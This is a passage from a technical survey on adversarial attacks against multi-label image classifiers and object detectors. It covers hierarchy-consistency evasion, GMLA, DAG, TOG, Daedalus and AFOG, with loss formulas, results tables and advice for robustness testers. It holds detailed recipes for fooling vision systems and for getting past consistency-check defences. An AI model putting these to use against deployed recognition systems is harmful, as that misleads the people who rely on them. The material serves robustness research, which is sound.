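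Kong and colleagues added their own mutation rule to step 3 to improve the search. The search takes many queries, about 5,000 per photograph with 50 perturbations and 100 rounds. It works better if the service returns scores, because a list of labels does not show whether a candidate has moved a label closer to its threshold. An attacker who cannot send so many queries can use images computed on another model, including those from a trained generator, which a later section covers.

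### Newer attacks and classifiers

*Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) combines the universal attack with a free choice of target labels. Preparing a perturbation for every possible set of targets is infeasible, since 80 labels allow about 24 million sets of five. Mahmood and Elhamifar learn perturbations for individual labels and combine them for the set the attacker chooses, so the number of perturbations to learn grows with the number of labels rather than the number of sets. This assumes that the perturbations for different labels act independently, which can fail because hiding one label may remove another, as in the two-pixel example.

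Other researchers have retested some of the older attacks on later classifiers, and ML-CW worked best. In van Thiel's test on Query2Label, a 2021 classifier, ML-CW flipped 76.6 of 80 labels, though its largest change to any value was 0.32 (82/255). ML-DP flipped only 8.6 labels and changed at least one value by almost the full range. Both attacks minimise the L2 norm, so comparing them by the L-infinity norm is somewhat unfair. Neither Liu and colleagues nor van Thiel repeated the tests of Rank I, Rank II or *TkML-AP*.

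All the classifiers in these repeated tests have a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model can tag images by comparing them with written descriptions, so its scores depend on the wording of the labels as well as on the image. The success rates above therefore do not carry over to such a model. A tester can still apply the same losses to the similarity scores, and should repeat the attack for each wording the system uses.

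## How relations between labels affect an attack

An attacker who hides one label and preserves all the others may produce an answer that makes no sense. Suppose a classifier can return both "dog" and the broader label "animal", and an attack on the street photograph removes only "dog". The answer then includes "animal" but no specific kind of animal, and a simple check could expose the attack.

Some relations between labels are logical, such as every dog being an animal, while others are only statistical, such as forks usually appearing with tables. A defender can reject an answer that breaks a logical rule, but rejecting every fork without a table would throw away correct answers, such as a fork in a drawer. Both kinds of relation also affect the network's scores. A network trained on thousands of photographs labelled both "dog" and "animal" tends to raise or lower the two scores together,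 so an attack on one label often changes the score of the other.

### Checking answers against a hierarchy

*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* uses a hierarchy of labels to detect attacks, and then shows how an attacker can avoid detection. The hierarchy's broader labels come from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. Adding them extended the 20 labels of VOC to 35 and 80 labels of NUS-WIDE to 116, and the researchers trained their classifiers on the longer lists.

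An answer is consistent if every parent label in it comes with at least one of its children. The paper adds that a parent must be absent when all its children are absent, which restates the same rule. This rule allows "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle", although the paper describes that answer as a sign of an attack. A tester who builds such a check should therefore also require every child label to come with its parent. The first rule can also fail on clean images. VOC's only labels under "animal" are bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep, so a classifier that correctly returns "animal" for a giraffe breaks the rule.

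To evade the check, an attacker has to change the related labels as well. For hiding a label, the paper's algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the label to hide.
2. Add each of its children that the classifier returned, unless the child has another parent in the answer. Repeat down the hierarchy.
3. Add each of its parents that the classifier returned, unless the parent has another child in the answer. Repeat up the hierarchy.
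4. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) on the expanded set.

In the street photograph, hiding "dog" also requires hiding "animal", but "organism" can stay because the person is an organism too. Hiding "car" requires hiding "motor vehicle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". If the photograph also contained a bicycle, the attack would have to hide only "car" and "motor vehicle".

The graph-based attacks GMLA-α and GMLA-β apply the losses of MLA-α and MLA-β from the previous section to the expanded set. The table shows the results for ML-GCN when each attack hid one randomly chosen label with an L-infinity budget of 0.004, or about 1/255. The local check covers the part of the hierarchy around the hidden label, and the global check covers the whole hierarchy. All values are percentages of the attacked images.

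| Attack | VOC: label hidden | VOC: also passes local check | VOC: also passes global check | NUS-WIDE: label hidden | NUS-WIDE: also passes local check | NUS-WIDE: also passes global check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA-α | 100 | 62.7 | 28.1 | 100 | 55.9 | 4.8 |
| MLA-β | 99.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 97.7 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| GMLA-α | 100 | 95.6 | 55.0 | 99.8 | 80.5 | 15.7 |
| GMLA-β | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

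MLA-β nearly always failed the check because it preserves the parents of the label it hides. MLA-α often removes the parents by accident, but it also disturbs labels elsewhere in the hierarchy, which the global check detects. GMLA-β changes the related labels and preserves the rest, so the check never detected it. The budget was large enough for every attack to hide its label almost every time, so these results do not show how much more perturbation an attack needs to keep the labels consistent.

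The detection rates cover only attacked images. Before relying on such a check, a tester should measure how often clean images fail it.

### When the gradients for different labels conflict

Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect that the conflict between the two parts of MLA-β's loss, mentioned in the previous section, comes from the network learning spurious correlations between labels in training. The conflict grows with the number of labels to preserve, because their combined gradient grows too.

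Their 2024 attack, GMLA, also expands the set of target labels with a hierarchy, but it treats preservation as a constraint. Let g_T be the gradient of the loss on the labels to change and g_O the gradient of the loss on all other labels. The attack takes v = sign(g_T), as PGD does, and removes the part of v that lies along g_O:

v′ = v − (v · g_O / ‖g_O‖²) g_O

It then scales v′ so that its largest entry equals the budget. Small steps along v′ leave the total loss on the other labels unchanged.

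Suppose an image has three values, the gradient of the target loss is g_T = (3, 1, 2), and the gradient of the loss on the other labels is g_O = (2, 0, −1). PGD with a step of 2 changes the image by (2, 2, 2), which to first order raises the target loss by 12 and the loss on the other labels by 2. Removing the component of the sign vector (1, 1, 1) along g_O gives v′ = (0.6, 1, 1.2), which is scaled to (1, 1.67, 2). With this change, the target loss rises by only 8.7, but the loss on the other labels stays the same.

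The constraint applies only to the sum of the other labels' losses, so one of those labels can flip while another becomes more certain. When g_T and g_O point in similar directions, the attack scales both to length one and moves along their difference instead.

Mahmood and Elhamifar tested one-label attacks on ML-GCN with a budget of 0.01, or 2.6/255. The next table gives the percentage of images on which the target label changed, the percentage on which it changed and the answer was also consistent, and the percentage of unrelated labels that flipped.

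| Attack | VOC: changed | VOC: changed and consistent | VOC: unrelated flips | NUS-WIDE: changed | NUS-WIDE: changed and consistent | NUS-WIDE: unrelated flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA-α | 100 | 75.5 | 4.9 | 99.7 | 43.5 | 1.5 |
| MLA-β | 99.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 96.4 | 27.4 | 0.4 |
| MLA-LP | 56.1 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| GMLA | 100 | 99.4 | 2.7 | 99.2 | 95.8 | 0.5 |

GMLA's answers almost always passed the hierarchy check, but the attack still flipped 2.7% of the unrelated labels on VOC, or nearly one label per image.

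The projection mattered more on OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels. MLA-β's success rate dropped sharply as the number of target labels rose from one to five. At five targets, MLA-α flipped 0.87% of the unrelated labels (about 84), and GMLA flipped 0.06% (about 6). MLA-LP did not converge.

Results for the simpler attacks depend heavily on the test setup. On VOC with ML-GCN, MLA-β passed the global check on 5.1% of images in the 2022 paper but gave consistent answers on 68.9% in the 2024 paper. The later test used a larger budget and averaged over target classes instead of drawing a random label for each image, but the size of the gap remains unexplained.

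### How many labels a fixed budget can flip

Targeted attacks change chosen labels, but a defender may also want to know the worst an untargeted attack can do. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, define attackability as the largest number of labels that a perturbation within the budget can make wrong. Their bound covers linear classifiers and feed-forward networks with L2 budgets:

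loss under attack ≤ loss on clean images + C · μ

Here μ is the budget, and the loss is the L2 distance between the classifier's scores and the correct answers, which are +1 for present labels and −1 for absent ones. C is the larger of 1 and the product, over all layers, of the steepest slope of the layer's activation function and the spectral norm of its weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch an input.

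The bound also limits the number of wrong labels. A wrong label is at least 1 away from its correct value, so k wrong labels give a loss of at least √k. An image can therefore have at most (clean loss + Cμ)² wrong labels. With a clean loss of 0.5 and a budget μ of 0.5, the limit is 2 wrong labels if C is 2 and 20 if C is 8.

For deep networks, the bound is far too loose to be useful. If each of 50 layers can stretch its input by a factor of 1.5, C is about 600 million, and the bound allows every label to flip. A large C doesn't show that an attack flipping every label exists. For a linear classifier with a threshold of 0, halving all the weights halves C but changes no decision, so a smaller C doesn't necessarily mean a more robust classifier.

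The bound depends on the rank of the weights when it extends from the training images to new ones. Rank is the number of independent patterns from which a layer computes its outputs. A final layer of rank 5 computes all 80 label scores from five patterns, which ties the labels closely together. The possible gap between results on training images and on new ones grows with rank, so it is smaller for classifiers whose labels share a few patterns. It also shrinks as the number of training images increases.

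Finding the worst set of labels exactly is infeasible for long label lists, so Yang and colleagues estimate it with a greedy search called GASE:

1. Start with no target labels and no perturbation.
2. For every remaining label, divide the distance of its score from the threshold by the length of its gradient. This estimates how large a change would flip the label.
3. Add one of the labels with the smallest values to the targets.
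4. Run PGD against all the targets together, and repeat from step 2 until the perturbation reaches the budget.

How easily an attack can hide a label depends as much on the gradient of the label's score as on the confidence. In the street photograph, the car's score is 0.41 above the threshold and the dog's is 0.12 above it. If the gradients have lengths of 0.41 and 0.06, dividing each margin by its gradient length gives estimated distances of 1 for the car and 2 for the dog, so the car is easier to hide.

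A simpler greedy search attacks each remaining label to find the easiest one to add to the set it flips. Flipping 10 of 80 labels that way takes 764 attacks, compared with 9 for GASE. Yang and colleagues tested GASE on two image datasets, VOC 2012 and satellite photographs of the Amazon, and on two datasets without images. GASE flipped about as many labels as the simpler search or more, and both did better than choosing labels at random. Increasing the total loss flipped few labels, partly because it pushed labels that were already wrong even further from the threshold. Any greedy search can miss the worst case, so an attacker may be able to flip more labels than these searches found.

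Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty on the nuclear norm of the weights. It favours low rank, and in the deep networks it applied only to the final layer. A stronger penalty left fewer labels open to attack on all four datasets but reduced accuracy on clean data. The nuclear norm is the sum of the weights' singular values and the spectral norm is the largest of them, so the penalty lowers the spectral norm as well as the rank. The experiment cannot show which of the two changes helped.

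### Rejecting answers that break logical rules

*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader set of rules than a hierarchy. Its introductory example has four labels and four rules: a cat is an animal, a motorbike is a vehicle, a vehicle is not an animal, and every image shows at least one of the four.

They turn each rule into a penalty between 0 and 1. For "a dog is an animal", with p for the classifier's score, the penalty is

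p(dog) · (1 − p(animal))

If the classifier gives dog 0.9 and animal 0.95, the penalty is 0.045. If an attack lowers animal to 0.2 while dog stays at 0.9, the penalty rises to 0.72. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the penalties for all rules and rejects the image if the total exceeds a limit. Melacci and colleagues set this limit so that the classifier rejected about 10% of clean validation images, which would be a serious drawback in many applications.

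The same penalties can guide training on images without labels. When only 30% of the training images had labels, some of them incomplete, adding the penalties to the training of a network with a retrained final block raised its F1 score on clean images from 59.3 to 64.0 on CIFAR-100 and from 69.1 to 71.0 on PASCAL-Part. PASCAL-Part labels objects and their parts, and one rule for it is that a handlebar belongs to a bicycle or a motorbike.

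If-then rules can't detect an attack that hides every label, because a rule such as "a dog is an animal" holds whenever the dog label is absent. Only a rule that requires at least one label can detect it. Melacci and colleagues gave rules of this type, or rules making the main classes mutually exclusive, ten times the weight of the others. On open collections such as COCO, requiring at least one label would also reject photographs that contain none of the listed objects.

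The test attack lowers the score of the weakest present label and raises the score of the strongest absent one, moving on to other labels as these cross their thresholds. An attacker who knows the rules relating the labels adds the total penalty for breaking them to the loss, which steers PGD toward predictions that are wrong but consistent with the rules.

Melacci and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew neither the rules nor the model's parameters and computed the attack on a similar network. Rejection clearly improved accuracy under this attack. The improvement was smallest on CIFAR-100, where the rules only linked each class to a broader one and many adversarial images received a matching pair of wrong labels. The defence worked better with more rules, and it still helped when a few of them were wrong.

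An attacker with full access to the model and the rules did much more damage. Rejection still helped a little. On a dataset of animal photographs, the attacker also needed larger perturbations to cause the same loss of accuracy in classifiers trained with the rules. But the attacker could always get past the defence with a large enough budget. The largest budget tested was an L2 norm of 2.

Accuracy in these tests counts every rejected adversarial image as correct, so a classifier that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. Testers should always report the rejection rate on clean images alongside this accuracy. The attacker with full access knew both the rules and the parameters, while the weaker one knew neither, so comparing them doesn't show how much knowing the rules helped on its own. The knowledge-graph attacks partly separate the two effects, because all of them had full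 access to the model. With the same budget, the global check detected 95% of successful MLA-β attacks on VOC and no GMLA-β attacks.

### Whether correlated labels make a model easier to attack

Correlation between labels helps an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible and hinders one who wants to change a single label. Suppose nine labels each need a score change of 1 to flip, and each has a gradient of length 1. If all nine gradients point in the same direction, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 flips all nine labels, but no perturbation can flip only one. If the gradients are at right angles to each other, flipping all nine takes a norm of 3, but flipping only one takes a norm of 1.

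Several findings fit this account. *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021), by Yang, Han and Zhang, links attackability to how well a perturbation for one label carries over to others, and proposes a training penalty that suppresses this transfer. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues argue that attacks that ignore correlations between labels use larger perturbations than necessary. Relations between labels can also hinder an attack, as when the gradient conflicts that Mahmood and Elhamifar found made MLA-β fail on OpenImages as the number of targets grew.

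The low-rank results seem to contradict the transfer results. A low-rank final layer should make the labels' gradients more alike and so increase transfer between labels, yet Yang and colleagues found that the nuclear-norm penalty made classifiers harder to attack. This may be because the penalty affected the size of the weights, or because it lowered accuracy and so changed which labels were left to flip.

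Comparisons between classifiers are also inconclusive. The 2022 knowledge-graph paper reports that attacks on ML-GCN were easier to detect than attacks on two classifiers that do not explicitly learn relations between labels. For MLA-α on VOC, the global check detected 72% of successful attacks on ML-GCN, 43% on a classifier with an independent decision for each label, and 37% on a classifier trained with a loss for rare labels. For MLA-β, the three rates were between 92% and 95%. The higher rate for ML-GCN under MLA-α may mean that the attack spread to more labels, which is a weakness in a system without a consistency check.

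Label correlation also appears in a classifier that has no mechanism for learning it. In the classifier that decides each label independently, MLA-α hid the target on nearly every VOC image, and in 87% of those cases the surrounding labels stayed consistent even though the attack was not instructed to keep them so. The three classifiers also differ in design and training, so none of these tests isolates the effect of correlation. A tester could isolate it by training one network several times, varying the strength of a penalty on transfer between labels, and comparing only the versions with similar accuracy on clean images. For each version, the tester would measure how many labels an untargeted attack flips within a fixed budget and how large a perturbation is needed to change one label while preserving the rest.

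## Attacking an object detector

An attack can hide a dog from a multi-label classifier by lowering the "dog" score below the threshold, but a detector can find the same dog through many different candidate boxes. YOLOv3 computes 10,647 candidate boxes for an input of 416 by 416 pixels, and Faster R-CNN starts from about twice as many. If 200 candidates cover the dog and an attack succeeds on 99% of them, two remain. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes one, and the detector still outputs the other. An attack therefore has to succeed on many candidates at once, including some that appear only after the image has changed.

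### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated every candidate region, or proposal, as a separate classification problem and attacked all of them at once. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), was one of the first attacks on detectors. It minimises

L = Σₙ [ f(lₙ) − f(l′ₙ) ]

where f(lₙ) is the raw score of proposal n for its correct class and f(l′ₙ) is its raw score for a wrong class. Against Faster R-CNN the attack runs as follows.

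1. Run the detector on the clean image and collect its proposals. Keep those that overlap a true object with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.1 and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1.
2. Draw a random reassignment of the classes for this image, so that every dog proposal receives the same wrong label, such as "sofa".
3. Run the network and find the proposals that still have the correct class on top. These are the active targets.
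4. For each active target, subtract the gradient of the correct score from the gradient of the wrong score, and add up the results.
5. Scale the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, and add it to the image.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no active target remains, or for at most 150 iterations.

Step 3 drops proposals that the detector already misclassifies, so the loss covers only those the attack still has to change. Suppose one dog proposal scores 5 for dog and 2 for sofa, while another scores 2 for dog and 2.5 for sofa. The attack could lower the loss by pushing the second proposal further towards sofa, but the detector would still report the dog from the first. With the second dropped, the gradient comes only from the first.

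DAG changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) changes every value by the same magnitude. If the summed gradient for three values is (4, −1, 0.5), DAG changes them by (0.5, −0.125, 0.0625), and a PGD step of size 0.5 would change them by (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). DAG has no perturbation budget, so the total change depends on the number of iterations. Xie and colleagues report averages of 47 and 41 iterations for the two detectors.

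The proposals in step 1 come from the clean image, but the detector makes new proposals for the attacked image and may classify them correctly. To address this, Xie and colleagues raised the IoU limit for NMS in the proposal stage from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the attack, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. For a dog 100 pixels wide, a limit of 0.7 deletes a lower-scoring box of the same size if it is less than 18 pixels to the side, while a limit of 0.9 deletes it only within 5 pixels. With the denser set, nearly every box the detector might later propose is within a few pixels of one that the attack already causes it to misclassify. Raising the limit made the attack stronger but also increased the number of iterations it needed. A tester who uses this method should restore the normal limit before scoring the detector.

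Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) for Faster R-CNN with two older backbones, ZFNet and VGG-16.

| Backbone and training data | Clean | DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
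| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The last column shows results after the rows and columns of each perturbation were shuffled, which kept the size of the changes but destroyed their pattern. The shuffled perturbations barely affected the detectors, so the damage from the original ones came from their pattern rather than the amount of noise.

The perturbations were very small, with a typical change per pixel value of 0.2 to 0.4 of one step on the scale from 0 to 255 (converted from the paper's measure). The procedure clips values to the valid range but does not round them, so a tester should save the images as ordinary files before comparing these results with others.

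### The region proposal stage

Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) attacks the network that proposes regions. Chow and colleagues give its loss as

Σⱼ zⱼ · [ log Cⱼ + ‖bⱼ − τ‖² ]

where Cⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j, bⱼ is its box, τ is a set of large offsets, and zⱼ is 1 for proposals that the network takes for objects and 0 for the rest. Minimising the loss lowers the objectness scores and pushes the boxes away from the objects. At each step the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign.

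Lowering objectness may not be enough to hide an object. Faster R-CNN passes on its 300 highest-ranked proposals however low their scores, and Ren and colleagues found that 1,000 randomly drawn proposals worked almost as well as the top-ranked ones. The second term therefore matters, because a proposal whose box has moved off the dog contains little for the second network to recognise.

The objectness term also gives the least weight to the most confident proposals. If a sigmoid function produces the score, the gradient of log C with respect to the raw score is 1 − C, which is 0.01 for a proposal at 0.99 and 0.4 for one at 0.6. The loss −log(1 − C) has a gradient of C, so it gives the most weight to the most confident proposals, which are the hardest to suppress.

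When RAP succeeds, the detector misses objects or returns badly placed boxes. RAP cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN on VOC from 67.4 to 4.8. A one-stage detector has no proposal network, so an attacker cannot compute RAP directly on one.

### Objectness, class and box losses

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, use the loss that trains the detector. TOG stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". For YOLOv3 the loss is

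L = L_obj + λ₁ · L_noobj + λ₂ · L_loc + L_prob

Training assigns each true object to particular candidates. L_obj penalises those candidates for low objectness, L_noobj penalises all others for high objectness, L_loc measures errors in the boxes, and L_prob measures errors in the classes. The sum includes all candidates, even those that the confidence threshold and NMS later remove. Training changes the parameters to lower this loss, whereas TOG changes the image while keeping the parameters fixed.

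The attacker sets the goal by choosing the list of objects that the loss treats as correct. To make objects vanish, the attacker uses an empty list and lowers the loss, which then consists only of L_noobj, the sum of −log(1 − Cᵢ) over all candidates. The attack recomputes every score at each step, so a candidate that becomes confident halfway through immediately enters the gradient. DAG needs a dense set of proposals because it doesn't pick up newly confident candidates this way.

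The table shows the modes of TOG on VOC, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and ten iterations for all but the universal attack.

| Mode | List treated as correct | Direction | YOLOv3 mAP | SSD300 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | 83.4 | 78.1 |
| Vanishing | Empty | Lower the loss | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| Fabrication | Clean detections | Raise the loss | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Mislabelling, runner-up class | Clean detections with the second most likely class | Lower the loss | 4.6 | 2.8 |
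| Mislabelling, least likely class | Clean detections with the least likely class | Lower the loss | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Universal vanishing | Empty, over 12,800 training images | Lower the loss | 14.2 | 31.8 |

Attacks aimed at the least likely class lowered mAP more than attacks aimed at the second most likely class, but this does not show that unlikely labels are easier to force. A low mAP shows only that the detector's predictions were inaccurate, so a tester has to count separately how many objects received the intended label.

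The universal attack uses the same perturbation for every image. For a smaller version of YOLOv3, computing this perturbation took 8 hours, and applying it then took 0.0014 seconds per image. Computing a new vanishing attack for each image took 0.37 seconds.

The name "fabrication" is used for attacks with two different losses. In *TOG*, the attack raises the detector's whole loss, computed against the clean detections. Chow and colleagues' later comparison calls that attack "untargeted" and uses "fabrication" for one that raises only the objectness loss, computed against an empty list of objects. This second attack pushes objectness up everywhere but does not directly act on the existing boxes or classes. A report on a fabrication test should therefore give the formula for the loss.

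### Non-maximum suppression

NMS removes duplicates only if they overlap, so an attacker can defeat it by shrinking the boxes. Suppose two boxes around the dog are 100 pixels wide and 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, and NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes the weaker one. If an attack shrinks both to a width of 10 pixels around their centres, they no longer touch and NMS keeps both. The attack called Daedalus works in this way and fills the output with small false boxes. A loss for such an attack needs two parts:

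Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ)² + λ · wᵢhᵢ / (WH) ]

Here sᵢ is the confidence of box i, wᵢ and hᵢ are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. Minimising the first part keeps boxes above the confidence threshold, and minimising the second makes them small.

PhantomSponges also attacks NMS, but its goal is to slow detection by adding many false boxes while preserving the original detections. DETR has no NMS for either attack to target, but an attacker can still make such a detector report false objects.

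### Attention in transformer detectors

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, present AFOG, short for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient. Despite the name, its "attention map" belongs to the attack and not to the detector. It is a grid A with one number per pixel that strengthens or weakens the perturbation P at that point:

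x′ = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

The map A starts at 1 everywhere and P starts as random noise. At each step, the attack updates P with the sign of its gradient, as PGD does, and updates A with its normalised gradient. If the budget is 8 and P is 7 at some pixel, a map value of 0.2 reduces the change to 1.4. A value of 1.5 would raise it to 10.5, which the projection Π cuts back to 8. The loss adds up how far the detector's box and class predictions have moved from those on the clean image. The attack therefore needs no access to the detector's internal attention and also works on convolutional detectors.

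The learned map accounts for only part of AFOG's damage. Yahn and colleagues report that it improved the attack by 15.1% on average. The largest improvement was 30.6%, on a detector whose mAP fell from 56.9 to 7.3 and would have fallen to about 10 without the map. When AFOG failed, it usually failed on the main subject of the photograph, and the map had concentrated on the wrong pixels. The attack took 1.5 seconds per image on DETR and 54 seconds on EVA, which has a billion parameters, so attacking EVA on 5,000 images would take about 75 hours.

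*Corrupting Attention* attacks the detector's attention. In DETR's encoder, each position on the feature grid computes a score, or logit, for every position. A softmax turns these logits into weights that add up to one, and the position combines the features of all positions using these weights. For each position inside a box detected with a confidence above 0.5, the attack chooses a corrupted row of logits. It then uses PGD to minimise the mean squared difference between the actual and corrupted logits, with no detection term in the loss.

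The next table shows how four kinds of corruption change a row with logits 5, 2, 1 and 0, and gives the mAP of DETR and DINO under each. DINO is a later transformer detector with a Swin-L backbone. It uses deformable attention, in which each position reads from a few learned locations instead of all of them.

| Corruption | Target logits | DETR mAP | DINO mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
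| Random noise, same budget | | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion: equal weights | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: reversed order | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression: peak moved to the least relevant position | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation: shuffled | for example 1, 5, 0, 2 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

Attacking only the last of DETR's six encoder layers lowered its mAP to 0.97, about the same as attacking all six (1.03). Attacking any other single layer left an mAP between 2.6 and 7.4.

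*Corrupting Attention* includes only the general version of AFOG in its comparison. Yahn and colleagues also tested AFOG-V, which makes objects vanish by treating an empty list as correct, and AFOG-F, which fabricates objects. All the attacks in the next table used a budget of 8/255 and ten iterations.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 0.97 |
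| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 11.56 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | not tested |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | not tested |

Dispersion is clearly the strongest attack on DETR, but AFOG-V did more damage than dispersion on all six DINO detectors tested with both. Re-ranking beat AFOG-V on DINO with Swin-L (1.44 against 2.4), the only DINO detector for which *Corrupting Attention* reports re-ranking results. The evidence that attacking attention works better than attacking the output is therefore good for DETR but weak for detectors with deformable attention, such as DINO.

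An attacker can also redirect attention with visible patches. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam et al. (2025) used one patch to steer deformable attention towards a second patch that carried the adversarial pattern. This reduced average precision on COCO to 0%.

### Whether detectors need larger changes than classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled Faster R-CNN with a tiny change to a single photograph of a stop sign or a face. They needed large changes when one pattern had to work from many distances and angles. They concluded that fooling a detector takes large changes to an object's appearance, but their experiments support this only for patterns that must work across many views. They also suggested that the box prediction step acts as a natural defence.

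To find such a pattern, they filmed stop signs from an approaching camera, mapped one shared pattern onto the sign in each frame, and adjusted the pattern to lower the sign's average score across the frames. The search changed each pixel value by one step per iteration and took hundreds or thousands of iterations. Adding a penalty for distance from the normal sign changed the pattern, but its difference from the normal sign was still not small.

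In Lu and colleagues' test with faces, a small perturbation computed on 60 video frames hid the face in all 60, but the detector still found it in 16 of 20 frames from a new video. With a large perturbation, the detector found it in only 1 of the 20. Small perturbations also failed under simple processing. Halving the resolution and then restoring it let the detector find all 10 stop signs that had been hidden with single-image attacks. For one pattern that worked across views, the same processing raised the number of detected signs only from 1 to 8 out of 110. Printed attacks were harder still, and of three printed signs only the one with the most extreme pattern worked reasonably well.

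Other work contradicts the idea of a natural defence against attacks on digital images. DAG, which appeared earlier in 2017, and the later attacks TOG and AFOG all bring mAP close to zero by changing each pixel value by a few steps. However, AFOG lost most of its effect on DETR after resizing, which supports the claim that small changes are fragile. The universal version of TOG transfers to new photographs with a budget of 8/255, but it adds the same pattern to each finished image. That is easier than making a pattern on an object survive a change of distance or angle, so the result doesn't show that physical attacks would work across views. Lu and colleagues also found that patterns confined to a small part of the sign or face rarely worked across views. The patches by Alam et al. show that small regions can be enough on some later detectors, at least in digital images.

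### Telling a weak attack from a robust detector

A detector may keep a high mAP under attack because it is robust, or because the attack failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *NumbOD*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks against the same undefended Faster R-CNN. Their own attack pushes boxes towards the corner of the image, lowers the correct class's score and raises the background score. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

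| Attack | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.98 | 74.45 |
| RAP | 11.30 | 47.46 |
| FGSM, one step | 17.81 | 33.15 |
| PGD | 3.96 | 7.46 |
| DAG | 3.36 | 5.44 |
| NumbOD | 0.38 | 0.54 |

A tester who had used only RAP on VOC would have concluded that the detector kept almost two thirds of its accuracy under attack. Two signs suggest that the attack failed. RAP did less damage than FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, even though RAP changed the images far more (a normalised squared error of 0.62 against 0.02). RAP had also reduced the accuracy of a different Faster R-CNN on VOC to 4.8. The difference between the two detectors' results may come from the detector's design or from the attack's settings, but in either case the result is weak evidence of robustness.

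**Iterations.** Using many steps instead of one lowered mAP on COCO from 17.81 to 3.96. A tester should increase the number of iterations until mAP stops falling, and check that the steps together can reach the limit of the perturbation budget. Yahn and colleagues stopped AFOG after ten iterations, so some of its failed attacks might succeed with more.

**Loss choice.** DETA kept an mAP of 25.6 under the general AFOG attack but only 3.7 under AFOG-V. One possible reason is that AFOG's loss covers only objects that the detector found with a confidence above 0.5, while AFOG-V's empty target list makes the loss cover every prediction. It also matters where in the network the attacker computes the loss. In *Corrupting Attention*, the dispersion attack left an mAP of 0.97 when it worked on the logits and 7.96 when it worked on the weights after the softmax. The gradient of a softmax weight a with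 respect to its own logit is a(1 − a), which is about 0.001 when a is 0.001, so the attack gets almost no signal from most positions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the class term from their loss, mAP on COCO rose from 0.38 to 8.67. Removing any other single term, including the two that target fine image detail, left it at 0.41 or less. A test should include at least one loss that makes objects vanish and one that changes their class.

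**Blocked gradients.** NMS and the confidence threshold pass no gradient back to the boxes they delete. If an attack computes its loss only on the final output, with a threshold of 0.5, and lowers a dog's score from 0.62 to 0.49, the box drops out of the loss and the attack stops lowering its score. Software that computes mAP usually keeps boxes with much lower confidence, so the dog at 0.49 can still count as a correct detection. Computing the loss on the raw candidate boxes, as TOG does, avoids this. A tester can check the gradient by moving every pixel value a tiny step in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the absolute gradient values add up to 500, a step of 0.0001 should raise the loss by about 0.05.

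The direction of the update also needs checking, because the equations for AFOG add the gradient of the loss to the perturbation, but the pseudocode in the same paper subtracts it. Under the paper's definition of the loss, subtracting would make the detector more confident in its original predictions. Plotting the loss at each iteration would reveal this error.

An attack can fool the detector on every box in its loss and still fail, because the detector may find the object through a candidate box that the loss left out. To check for this, the tester should run the complete detector on the finished image and find the candidate behind each object it still reports. If that candidate was missing from the loss, the attack needs a denser set of targets, as in DAG, or has to collect the candidates again at every step.

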